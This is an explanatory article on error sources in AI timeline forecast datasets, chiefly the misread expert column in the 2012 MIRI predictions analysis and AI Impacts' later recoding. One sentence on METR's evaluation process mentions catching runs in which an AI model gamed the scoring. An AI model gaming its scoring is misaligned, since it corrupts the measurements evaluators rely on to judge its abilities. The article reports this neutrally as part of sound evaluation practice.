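# Errors and corrections in the datasets behind AI timeline forecasts

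## How a timeline dataset is made and where errors enter

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a named level of ability, with or without probabilities. Researchers and futurists have made such forecasts for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists government officials, investors and laboratory leaders among the people who now have to plan around the question. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050 against the outcome, so readers have to judge it by how the forecaster arrived at it.

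Most readers see only a headline year, usually the year at which the pooled probability reaches 50%. That year applies to a specific definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys of AI researchers that define two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

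### Four kinds of dataset

The simplest kind of timeline dataset is a collection of public statements. Somebody searches books, articles, talks and interviews for sentences about when AI will arrive and enters them in a spreadsheet. This takes little money or effort, and it covers years when nobody ran a survey. But the speakers chose to make their predictions, and AI Impacts, a research group that maintains one such collection, expected volunteers to be concentrated among "people with exciting things to say or strong agendas" (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*).

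In a one-off survey, researchers pick a group, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and send all of them the same question. They can ask for the probability that AI will reach a certain level by a given year (a fixed-years question) or the year by which it will reach that level with a given probability (a fixed-probabilities question). The researchers can count how many people didn't reply. If a second survey some years later gives different results, though, they don't know whether opinions changed or different people replied.

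A repeated panel deals with that problem by going back to the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters with their own answers from nine months earlier. People still drop out of panels, so the comparison covers only those who stayed.

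Capability measurements record how well AI models perform and contain no opinions about the future. The evaluation organisation METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. Because a horizon is a duration, a forecaster who wants a year must decide what horizon would amount to the level of ability in question and then extend the trend to it. Changes to the measurements can therefore change the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a switch to a new version of METR's data among the reasons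 its forecasts moved.

### From a remark to a citation

The steps are easiest to see in a small, invented example. Suppose that five remarks about human-level AI survive from 2010. One person says "2030" in a talk and again in an interview. A second says "2045", a third thinks AI will come "not before 2060", and a fourth expects it "within a century".

First, someone has to find a prediction and record it with the speaker, the source and the date. The date matters because "within a century" means something different if the compiler copies the year of a 2015 reprint. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, a textbook account of what goes wrong in surveys, separates errors of representation (whom the researcher talks to) from errors of measurement (what the researcher learns from the answers), and a collected remark is open to both. The circumstances of the remark matter too, since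 even a truthful speaker can mislead. AI Impacts notes that a person who expects AI by 2020 will answer yes when asked whether it will arrive by 2060, and the dataset will then record 2060.

The next step is coding, which turns a statement into a dataset entry. "Within a century" isn't a year, so the coder has to supply one. *AI timeline prediction data* sets out the rules Stuart Armstrong used for one large collection. Armstrong took the midpoint of a range, which would put our invented 2010 remark at 2060. But Armstrong flagged phrases like "within thirty years" as judgement calls, asking "is that a range or an end-date?" If "within a century" is read as an end date, the remark becomes 2110. AI Impacts saw a problem with midpoints. People who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule puts their predictions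 50 years apart. The speaker may well have had no particular year in mind, in which case there is no correct year for the coder to enter.

A coder who records "not before 2060" as 2060 treats the earliest year the speaker would allow as the speaker's best guess.

Then the analyst decides what to leave out, such as entries that turn out not to be about human-level AI and answers that make no sense. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) dropped survey responses in which the probability of AI having arrived did not rise with the years, since an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. Duplicates require more judgement. Two identical remarks by one person in the same year look like one opinion, but if they were made fifteen years apart, after the field had changed, they might fairly count as two.

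What remains goes into the pool, and the analyst reduces it to one figure. The median is the middle value once the entries stand in order, or the point halfway between the two middle values if their number is even. The mean is the sum of the entries divided by how many there are. Here is what the five invented remarks yield, with "not before 2060" entered as 2060 throughout:

| | "Within a century" coded as 2060 | "Within a century" coded as 2110 |
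|---|---|---|
| Both "2030" entries kept | median 2045, mean 2045 | median 2045, mean 2055 |
| Duplicate dropped | median 2052.5, mean 2048.75 | median 2052.5, mean 2061.25 |

Two analysts can get different results from the same data without misreading or mistyping anything. If one keeps the duplicate and uses the midpoint of the century, the median and the mean are both 2045. If the other drops the duplicate and uses the end of the century, the median is 2052.5 and the mean is about 2061.

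Here, only removing the duplicate changes the median. Recoding the last remark doesn't affect it, because 2060 and 2110 both lie in the later half of the list. Every change affects the mean, especially changes to the latest dates. Entering the last remark as the year 3000 in the four-entry version leaves the median at 2052.5 but raises the mean to about 2284. A third analyst, who drops the duplicate and also leaves out "not before 2060", reasoning that a floor is not an estimate, gets a median of 2045 again, so two datasets can have the same median even when their entries differ considerably.

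Timeline forecasts are especially prone to this pull on the mean because a predicted date can't be earlier than the present but can be centuries later. Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave this as the reason the means in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* were always later than the medians. Their questionnaire accepted any year from 2012 to 5000 and also had a box for "never", but they left the "never" answers out of the averages. A mean can't include "never", which has no numerical value, but a median can if "never" is ranked after every year. For example, adding a fifth person who says "never" to the stricter version of the invented list makes the median 2060.

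A cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year, keeps more of the information. If the entries are bare dates, an analyst can approximate the curve by counting the share of entries that fall in or before each year. For the four-entry list with the century read as 2110, that share is 25% in 2030, 50% in 2045, 75% in 2060 and 100% in 2110. The curve first reaches 50% in 2045, but the median of the entries is 2052.5, because the curve is flat between 2045 and 2060 and the median is by convention the midpoint of that stretch. Two people who agree on every entry could therefore report dates 7.5 years apart, depending on which of these they use.

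A worse mistake is to read the share of speakers who name a year as the probability that AI will have arrived. None of the five speakers gave a probability. In the large surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fit a curve through them. Grace and colleagues then average these curves and use the year in which the average crosses 50% as their headline result. The resulting graph looks much like one that counts dates, but it shows an average probability rather than a share of speakers.

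METR's data go through comparable steps. Recording means running the models and timing the humans. Coding means deciding whether a run succeeded, which includes catching runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and human reviewers make the final decision. A fitted curve then pools the results. The headline result is a time horizon, which a forecaster must extrapolate to get a year.

By the time someone cites the result, the headline year has usually lost its context. The definition of AI tends to be dropped first, along with any assumption the question imposed, such as that scientific work continues without serious disruption. The spread of answers is lost too, so an answer of "within a century" has become part of the claim that "experts expect human-level AI around 2045".

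### Four kinds of fault

Something can go wrong at each of these steps, but "wrong" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

A mistake is a departure from what the analyst meant to do. A typist enters 2054 for 2045, and the median of the full invented list moves nine years. A formula that points at the wrong column can do more damage, and proofreading won't catch it because every entry is correct. Once someone points out a mistake, no one disputes it and the analyst fixes it. No one seems to have measured how common mistakes are in timeline data, but medicine offers a comparison. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled studies from 1978 to 2008 and found errors in 6.57% of values that staff had extracted from medical records. The rate was 0.29% where one person keyed in the data and 0.14% where two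 people did so independently. Extracting a year from an interview is much more like extracting a value from a medical record than keying in a form. At the 6.57% rate, a column of a hundred coded predictions would have six or seven wrong values, though the ranking of the methods probably applies to timeline data better than the exact rate does.

A defensible choice is one that another competent analyst would make differently. For example, "within a century" can be read as 2060 or 2110, and neither reading is an error to correct. An analyst can, however, state the choice and show how far the result moves under the alternative. Armstrong did something close to this by publishing a second copy of the data without the coded years and urging others to settle their own criteria before they began. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and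 Clelland, 2026) provides the best general evidence that such choices matter. In that project, 457 analysts re-examined claims from 100 published studies using the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a narrow tolerance, while 74% reached the same conclusion. The studies were not about AI, and the outcome was the size of an effect, not a date. The gap between the two figures is still relevant to timelines, because a change of method may shift a headline year such as 2045 without changing a broader conclusion such as "probably this century".

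To an outsider, a mistake and a defensible choice can look the same, because either can lead two people with the same data to different numbers. Aczel and colleagues list undiscovered processing errors alongside choices of method as sources of variation. Telling a mistake from a choice requires comparing the spreadsheet with what the analyst said they did. A duplicate left in the data is a choice if the analyst said duplicates were kept and a mistake if they said duplicates were removed, even though the resulting number is the same.

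A sentence can misreport a result even when the data and arithmetic are correct. Suppose the compiler of the invented list writes that the speakers "gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2045". The median is 2045, but it is the middle of a list of dates, not a probability the speakers gave. Fixing this error requires changing only the sentence. Such an error can do more harm than a typing error in the data, since most readers see only the sentence.

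Finally, a person who cites the dataset may misread it. The compiler reports the median accurately, but a later article claims that all the speakers of 2010 ruled out human-level AI before 2045, though one of them had said 2030 twice. The dataset needs no correction, and its compiler may never learn of the article. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering some 32,000 quotations. It found that 16.9% did not fully match the source and 8.0% seriously misrepresented it, with no improvement over the decades. In one of the milder cases, a paper cited "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Much of the writing on AI timelines appears on blogs and forums, without the editors and referees that medical journals have, so there is no obvious reason to expect a lower rate there.

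The real cases that follow come from the MIRI dataset of 95 public predictions, the small expert surveys and the lists that pool them, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and METR's time horizons. Grace (2016) reported "a spreadsheet construction and interpretation error" in the analysis of the MIRI dataset in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

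## The 2012 finding that experts and non-experts predict alike, and the misread column behind it

The MIRI dataset is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which paid for the work when it was still called the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, commissioned it. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for statements about the future of AI made since 1950, and the project kept 257 of them. It defined predictions broadly. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a first analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives "computers can't think because they don't have bodies" as an example. The dataset consists of the 95 statements that gave anything like a date for human-level AI.

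Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the institute, sorted the entries into categories. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned each one into a single year. Besides using the midpoint of ranges, he counted each survey as one entry, with the median expert's date, however many people had answered it. He used dates for partial or superintelligent AI without adjustment, since the list had few of either and roughly equal numbers of each. One of the 95 predictions is Armstrong's own, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He no longer stood by it in 2012 but still counted it, as a non-expert's prediction.

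### What the 2012 paper concluded

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether experts have any special insight into when AI will arrive. They wrote that they had marked each prediction as "expert" if it came from someone with a background in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, and "non-expert" if it came from a journalist, writer or amateur. This gave 62 expert predictions and 33 non-expert ones.

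Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala compared how far ahead people placed AI. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Because graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical, they saw a strong hint that both groups arrived at their dates by similar mental habits. A graph of 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had much the same shape. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign of experts adding anything.

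The reasoning was that people who know something about when AI will arrive should give different dates from people who don't. This is a weak test even with perfect data. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that lay people may get their dates from experts, in which case the two groups would agree however much the experts knew.

### The missing column

Grace had already used the public spreadsheet for much other work when she reported the error in May 2016. The main clue was that the spreadsheet has no column separating experts from non-experts.

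It does record how each speaker arrived at a prediction, under eight labels. "Causal model" covers predictions based on an account of what drives progress, and "noncausal model" covers those based on a trend alone, such as the growth of computing power. "Outside view" means grouping AI with other cases that seem to follow the same pattern. The remaining labels are "philosophical argument", "expert authority", "non-expert authority", "restatement" and "unclear". Armstrong and Sotala had explained six of the eight in their own paper, as a scheme for classifying methods.

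Exactly 62 entries carry the label "expert authority" and 33 do not, which matches the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. No other column could plausibly have been the source of those counts, and Sotala agreed that they must have come from this one. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the match.

The label "expert authority" describes the basis of a prediction, but the paper's comparison depended on who made it. Grace worked out from the comments in the spreadsheet that the label covers both experts who gave a date on intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The supposed comparison of experts with non-experts was therefore a comparison of the two rows below.

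| | Speaker is an expert | Speaker is not an expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert authority" (62 entries) | gives a date without further reasons | relies on the opinions of experts |
| Any other label (33 entries) | argues from a model, a trend or a philosophical point | relies on anything except expert opinion |

Restatements and unclear cases also went into the bottom row.

Some people were in both groups. Grace lists the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the mathematician I. J. Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Each had made several predictions, at least one with the label and at least one without. If Kurzweil explained one date by the growth of computing power and asserted another without explanation, he was counted as a non-expert for the first and an expert for the second. The two groups would be expected to look alike where they contained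 the same people, though these repeats make up only a little over 10% of the data.

Other people seem to have been in the wrong group. Ben Goertzel, Marcus Hutter and Kevin Warwick were among the non-experts, though Grace would count them as having worked in AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the magazine writer Brad Darrach were among the experts.

Without checking carefully, Grace found about ten entries whose placement was obviously doubtful, and thought another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. She thought expertise and "expert authority" were related, but too loosely for the result to be much evidence about experts. The comparison may still be somewhat informative. If ten entries are in the wrong group, five in each, then the 62 labelled as experts include 57 real experts and the 33 labelled as non-experts include five. The comparison would then show about 77% of any true difference.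 With twenty wrong entries, ten in each group, it would show about 54%. A very large difference would probably have been visible in the 2012 graphs, but a moderate one could easily have been lost in groups of this size.

### What the error leaves standing

Without the labels, the paper has no direct evidence that experts and non-experts predict alike. Some readers thought the mistake undermined the whole case against expert timelines. Sotala objected that it did not affect the other evidence: experts disagree widely with each other, many past predictions have turned out false, and psychological research suggests that expertise in this area should be very hard to develop.

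Armstrong and Sotala took their psychological argument from studies of where experts perform well, not from the dataset. Experts perform well mainly on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and a person predicting the arrival of human-level AI gets no feedback for decades.

The finding that predictions disagree widely also holds despite the misread column. Gaps of fifty years between predictions are common in the dataset, and moving people between groups can't remove a spread that wide. Many individual predictions must therefore be badly wrong, but AI Impacts pointed out that the collection as a whole may still be informative, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

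The argument from failed predictions has a more serious problem, which is unrelated to the column. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that current predictions probably have the same faults as the fifteen that had certainly failed, because the two groups look alike. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a selection bias in this inference. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three batches of ten-year predictions have failed, along with two batches of twenty-year predictions and one batch of thirty-year ones. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set, even if people predict the same way in every period. If the failed predictions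 and the full set look the same, later forecasters must have been predicting differently from earlier ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found similar distributions. This is some evidence that prediction habits haven't changed much, but it comes from a different comparison.

The misread column also does not affect one of the paper's negative results, because that test uses the predictors' ages and not their expert status. It tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it.

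### Four groups instead of two

Grace had hoped to classify people properly and rerun the comparison, but didn't have time and published the correction so that nobody would keep relying on the result. The closest substitute was a classification AI Impacts had already made for its own edited version of the dataset. It separates researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, from other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else.

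These groups do differ. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median year for predictions made since 2000 as 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for others. Armstrong used the same four groups for a replacement analysis, which Grace published with the correction. Its percentages are in the first two columns of figures here:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Implied number of predictions |
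|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse" and gave no counts. The group sizes in the last column are reconstructed. They reproduce every percentage (7 out of 13 is 54%, for example), and each is within one of the size that AI Impacts reports. If these sizes are right, the 13% for "others" is a single prediction. The apparently large gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is 7 out of 13 against 6 out of 22. By a standard exact test, a gap at least that big would occur about one time in six even if the groups didn't really differ.

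Armstrong read the table as showing that AGI researchers are optimistic, futurists are much like them and others are pessimistic. That is fair as a description and agrees with the medians. The table also allows a rough version of the test that Grace did not have time to run. If both kinds of AI researcher count as experts and everyone else as non-experts, 13 of 35 expert predictions (37%) fall 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 8 of 23 non-expert predictions (35%).

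The original finding therefore holds again for predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, but for a different reason. Each category now combines an optimistic group with a more pessimistic one, and the averages happen to be similar. The categories differ at longer range, with 17% of expert predictions and 30% of non-expert predictions more than 75 years ahead. Agreement between experts and non-experts also depends a good deal on how futurists are classified. If they count as experts, the shares at 10 to 25 years become 40% for experts and 13% for non-experts.

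### Whether the 15-to-25-year cluster survives

Another claim in the paper was that people tend to place AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they make the prediction. The misread column can't affect the total number of predictions in that range, because it only affects which ones are labeled expert. The 21 labeled expert and the 13 labeled non-expert add up to 34 of 95 predictions, or 36%.

Armstrong's replacement table also has 36% in its bottom row, and Armstrong concluded that every group except "others" still favoured that range. But the paper counted predictions 16 to 25 years ahead, while the new table covers 10 to 25, a range 1.5 times as wide. The same share in a wider range means a lower peak. The comparison isn't exact, because AI Impacts had removed some entries and read the dates by a different rule, but the table does not confirm the original cluster.

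The 95 predictions could not independently test the 15-to-25-year window, because a range chosen to fit the peak of their histogram would contain many of them. In the first analysis, in August 2012, Armstrong checked the stereotype that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away. The histogram didn't fit it well, and Armstrong remarked that 15 to 25 years would fit better. In the paper, later that year, "15 to 25 years" became one of two "folk theorems" that Armstrong and Sotala said they were testing. However, they called the experts' 34% only weak evidence.

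It is also unclear what the cluster would mean. When the paper came out, a commenter in a LessWrong thread, *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, suggested that experts might be converging on a date around the middle of the century. Most of the predictions were made in the last couple of decades the dataset covers, and if many people predict about the same year at about the same time, their predicted dates will also be about the same number of years away. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that the people making the predictions hardly ever cited one another. The commenter answered that people absorb many ideas they never cite.

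In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser gave some support to both sides. From a larger chart of forecasts by AI Impacts, he estimated by eye that the median predicted date had moved about a year later each year. He suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may guess that it is between 10 and 50 years away. But about 70% of the individual forecasts in the chart came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who share ideas may agree for that reason, rather than because of a general human habit.

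AI Impacts found "weak evidence" that people tend to predict AI in around 20 years, and little evidence that bias causes this. That seems about right. The data has a hump around 20 years, but 95 entries, many from the same people and the same years, can't support the claim that AI is always 20 years away.

### How the mistake got through

Sotala explained that he had coded the data one way and that, through "a communication error and a misunderstanding", a conclusion based on another reading had ended up in the paper. This could easily happen because Sotala had created the categories and Armstrong had done the first analysis that used them. When Armstrong used LessWrong to announce a later joint paper in 2014, the co-author who had helped classify the predictions, evidently Sotala, replied that he had little to do with writing it.

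There had been warnings. In an August 2012 post, Armstrong at first wrote that the database did not include the speakers' ages. A comment underneath explained that they were in a file Armstrong hadn't been looking at. Then, in the November thread about the paper, someone familiar with the data called the result about non-experts "maybe a little misleading", remembering that many of them had based their predictions on what experts said. The label "expert authority" would fit exactly such predictions. The friendly reply was "you probably saw the data more than I did", but nobody seems to have gone back to the spreadsheet to see how those people had been classified.

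Sotala was embarrassed by the error but proud that he and Armstrong had published their data, because otherwise Grace could not have found the mistake. He was surely right, since the paper's counts add up and its graphs look plausible, so a careful reader of the text alone would have had nothing to object to. Still, the spreadsheet had been online since 2012, and the error was not corrected until 2016. When asked how she had noticed it, Grace couldn't remember well. She guessed that she had wanted to see how AI Impacts' deletions would change the result, and had looked for the column that identified the experts.

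By then the finding had also appeared in a journal. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarised the 2012 results and repeated that there was no evidence of a difference between experts and non-experts. It added that, excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26 years for expert predictions and 27 for the rest. These figures depend on the same faulty split, and they would prove little even with correct labels, since two groups can be equally spread out around quite different years.

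The journal had accepted the paper in April 2013 and published it online a year later, so the error was in print twice before anyone reported it. Most of the paper is unaffected because it consists of case studies of five famous predictions, which don't use the column. One case study concerns Kurzweil, whom the authors judge to be an AI expert because of his career in the computer industry, although the data behind their statistics include him in both the expert and non-expert groups.

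## The same predictions recoded: how 95 entries became 65

In May 2015, a year before Grace reported the misread column, AI Impacts (2015) published its own version of the MIRI dataset. It has 65 entries instead of 95 and uses a different method to convert statements into years. The deleted entries are on a separate sheet of the spreadsheet, most with a reason for the deletion, so readers can restore any they think should have been kept.

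### What AI Impacts removed and added

Armstrong counted each survey as one entry, so a 1972 survey of 63 computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie apparently had the same weight as one sentence by one author. AI Impacts deleted the survey entries because it thought survey medians and individual statements were different enough to study separately. A commenter under *AI timeline predictions* had earlier wondered about splitting each survey into one entry per respondent, which would have made Michie's survey alone about 40% of the dataset. All three treatments are defensible and Armstrong had stated which one he used, so deleting the surveys was a choice rather than the correction of an error.

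The compilers had mistakenly entered some predictions twice because they found them in two sources. AI Impacts deleted the duplicates and fixed a few small typing errors.

Repeated predictions by one person are harder to judge. If someone made two predictions less than ten years apart, AI Impacts kept only one, though the ten-year cutoff is arbitrary. For one test in 2012, Sotala had used a stricter rule and kept only each person's earliest prediction, which reduced 65 usable predictions to 46.

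The most serious fault in the original dataset was that it recorded only one side of some questions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes two cases. In one, somebody had apparently asked a group of people whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The dataset listed the "within 70 years" answers as predictions of 70 years and ignored the rest. If the question had said 40 years, the dataset would have listed predictions of 40 years instead. In the other, Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which means conversing well enough to be taken for a human. The dataset included Kurzweil's "yes" but not Kapor's "no".

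The compilers were looking for dates by which AI would arrive, and these were such dates, so this was not a copying error. But it is hard to defend, because the wording of the question determines the result almost regardless of what people believe. AI Impacts deleted the batches it couldn't repair and described the problem as at least partly resolved. The deletion removed the distorted answers but did not bring back the people who said "never".

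It also dropped entries that did not seem to be about general AI. Armstrong had knowingly kept some predictions of partial AI and superintelligence, so a few of these deletions may overrule his choices rather than correct mistakes. It isn't always clear what a prediction is about. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, and warned that a reader would have to study the paper carefully to find out what counts as one.

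Finally, AI Impacts added some predictions it knew of that were missing from the original dataset, so it must have removed more than 30. Such additions fill gaps, but they can also bias a collection towards people its editors already read.

### Two years for one statement

Armstrong gave each statement a single year, while AI Impacts recorded up to two. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which the statement implies AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year by which it implies AI is less likely than not to exist. If someone says "AI will arrive in about 2045", both are 2045. If someone says "AI will not be here by 2080", the maximum improbable year is 2080 and there is no minimum probable year.

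Here is how the two methods treat a pair of similar remarks, if we imagine that both date from 2000:

| Remark | Armstrong's year | Probable year | Improbable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in about 100 years" | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 |
| "within about 100 years" | 2050 if read as a range, 2100 if read as an end date | 2100 | none |

The new method avoids the midpoint rule's 50-year gap, but the second speaker may think AI is likely by 2040 and have named 2100 only as an upper limit. In an extreme example from AI Impacts, a person who says that AI will obviously exist before 3000 gets a probable year of 3000. Probable years therefore tend to be too late. Improbable years tend to be too early, because someone who denies that AI will exist in 2050 may also doubt that it will exist in 2065.

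If a speaker has both years on record, the date at which they would give AI a 50% chance must lie between them. The median of those dates may not lie between the medians of the two columns, because some speakers appear in only one column.

The two terms are easy to mix up. *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) charts both kinds of year, but the caption swaps their descriptions, so the maximum improbable year is described as the date after which AI is more likely than not. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reproduces the chart with the same caption. The error doesn't affect any of the averages, but anyone who relied on the caption would have read the chart backwards.

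Neither method helps if the coder misunderstands the statement. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions*, a more recent list on LessWrong, asked why it gave 2035 for a prediction by the research group Forethought. The reader thought Forethought expected a century of progress in the decade after transformative AI arrived. The list had apparently counted the decade from the date of the prediction.

### How far the headline year moved

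AI Impacts reports these averages:

| | Armstrong's years, original entries | Armstrong's years, edited entries | Probable years | Improbable years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

Shrinking the dataset by almost a third did not change the median, but reading the remaining statements differently moved it by three or seven years. Limiting the set to predictions made since 2000 matters about as much, giving a median probable year of 2042. Someone could therefore correctly quote 2030, 2033, 2037 or 2042 from essentially the same collection.

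AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme predictions dominate them. One prediction, made in 2012, was for the year 3012. Based on AI Impacts' group sizes, about 59 entries have a probable year. If the 3012 prediction is one of them, leaving it out would lower the mean from 2067 to about 2051. That 16-year change is larger than the six-year change that all the edits together made to Armstrong's mean.

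AI Impacts did not rerun Armstrong and Sotala's tests on the edited data. The original tests' findings were mostly qualitative, such as whether two graphs looked different, so a different result might only have reflected a different person's judgment.

### The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers

The 18-year gap between the median predictions of AGI researchers (2033) and other AI researchers (2051) is based on 13 and 16 predictions, respectively, made since 2000. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers, presumably 11 of the 13, were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. A split that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. According to AI Impacts, the gap is about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 years between the least optimistic.

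Grace's colleague Paul, evidently Paul Christiano, did the sorting quickly, relying mostly on what he knew about the people and their fields, plus some Googling. He didn't think he had looked at the dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. Grace suspected that whom he considered a futurist might depend on how confident the person sounded about futuristic technology, and she advised against reading much into the difference between futurists and "others".

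Timing could also create a false gap. If everyone put AI the same number of years away but AGI researchers made their predictions earlier than their colleagues, their predicted dates would be earlier too. Among predictions made before 2000, the median date was 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists, at least partly because the AI researchers made theirs much earlier. AI Impacts had not checked whether timing had a similar effect on the later predictions. But those were all made between 2000 and 2015, so timing alone could hardly explain an 18-year gap. AGI researchers also place AI closer in Armstrong's replacement table, which counts years from the date of each prediction.

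The gap is probably real, then, but its cause is unclear. AGI researchers may know something that others don't. They may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people commonly do. Or optimists may be more likely to enter the subfield, and would then give earlier dates even if everyone were equally well informed. Grace found it hard to imagine that this last effect played no part, but recognized that all three explanations would produce similar curves. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the size of the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias, which puts the bias at about two decades at most. A pooled "expert" median can shift by about as much depending on what share of the experts work on AGI.

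### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed the Maes-Garreau law on the blog The Technium and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law concerns favourable predictions about future technology in general. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had found that the dates people predicted for uploading human minds into computers matched the years in which those people would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

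The strong form of the law, in which people predict AI for the very end of their lives, looks wrong for human-level AI. If it held, older people would predict shorter waits. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted AI for that year, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, and the correlation between age and predicted delay would be −1. In the edited dataset it is −0.017, or practically zero. A few enormous delays could hide a modest pattern in the correlation, but they would not distort Armstrong and Sotala's count of predictions near the speaker's expected death, which also went against the law. In an earlier count in *AI timeline predictions*, only 6 of 37 predictions were within five years of that date.

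A weaker form says only that people expect to live to see AI. Sotala tested this in a comment under *AI timeline predictions*, assuming that everyone lives to 80. Fewer than half of the predictions put AI within the speaker's lifetime (31 of 65, or 19 of 46 when each person counted once). However, Sotala included speakers of unknown age if their dates were so late that they would obviously be dead by then, and could not include those with earlier dates. The recording is again one-sided, this time in favour of late predictions, so the true share could well be over half and the weaker form may still hold.

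AI Impacts suggests the law might still hold for mind uploading, which could directly save a person from death. Human-level AI would not obviously do this, so people who hope to escape death have less reason to hope it arrives soon.

### The six earliest predictions

For its main comparison over time, AI Impacts divided the predictions at the year 2000, which it says it chose without conscious attention to the data. The two periods look alike. The correlation between the date of a prediction and the predicted delay is 0.13, and the shares of early and late forecasters who expect AI within any given number of years never differ by more than about 15 percentage points. But with only about 18 early predictions and 41 late ones, a standard test would not detect a difference smaller than about 38 points, so it could miss a substantial change in forecasting habits.

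The six predictions from before 1980 seem to be an exception. All six put AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole dataset. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

This figure is only right if the test was chosen in advance. AI Impacts does not give the assurance about 1980 that it gives about 2000, and someone who looked at the graph first might just as easily have remarked on a run of five optimistic or five pessimistic predictions. The chance that the first five fall on the same side of the median is 1 in 16, or about 6%. In defence of the cut-off, a commenter under *AI timeline predictions* noted in 2012 that the data contain hardly any predictions from about 1978 to 1994, so any dividing line in that gap would pick out much the same group. The calculation also treats the six predictions as independent,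 although the earliest AI scientists are one of the clusters that Muehlhauser identified.

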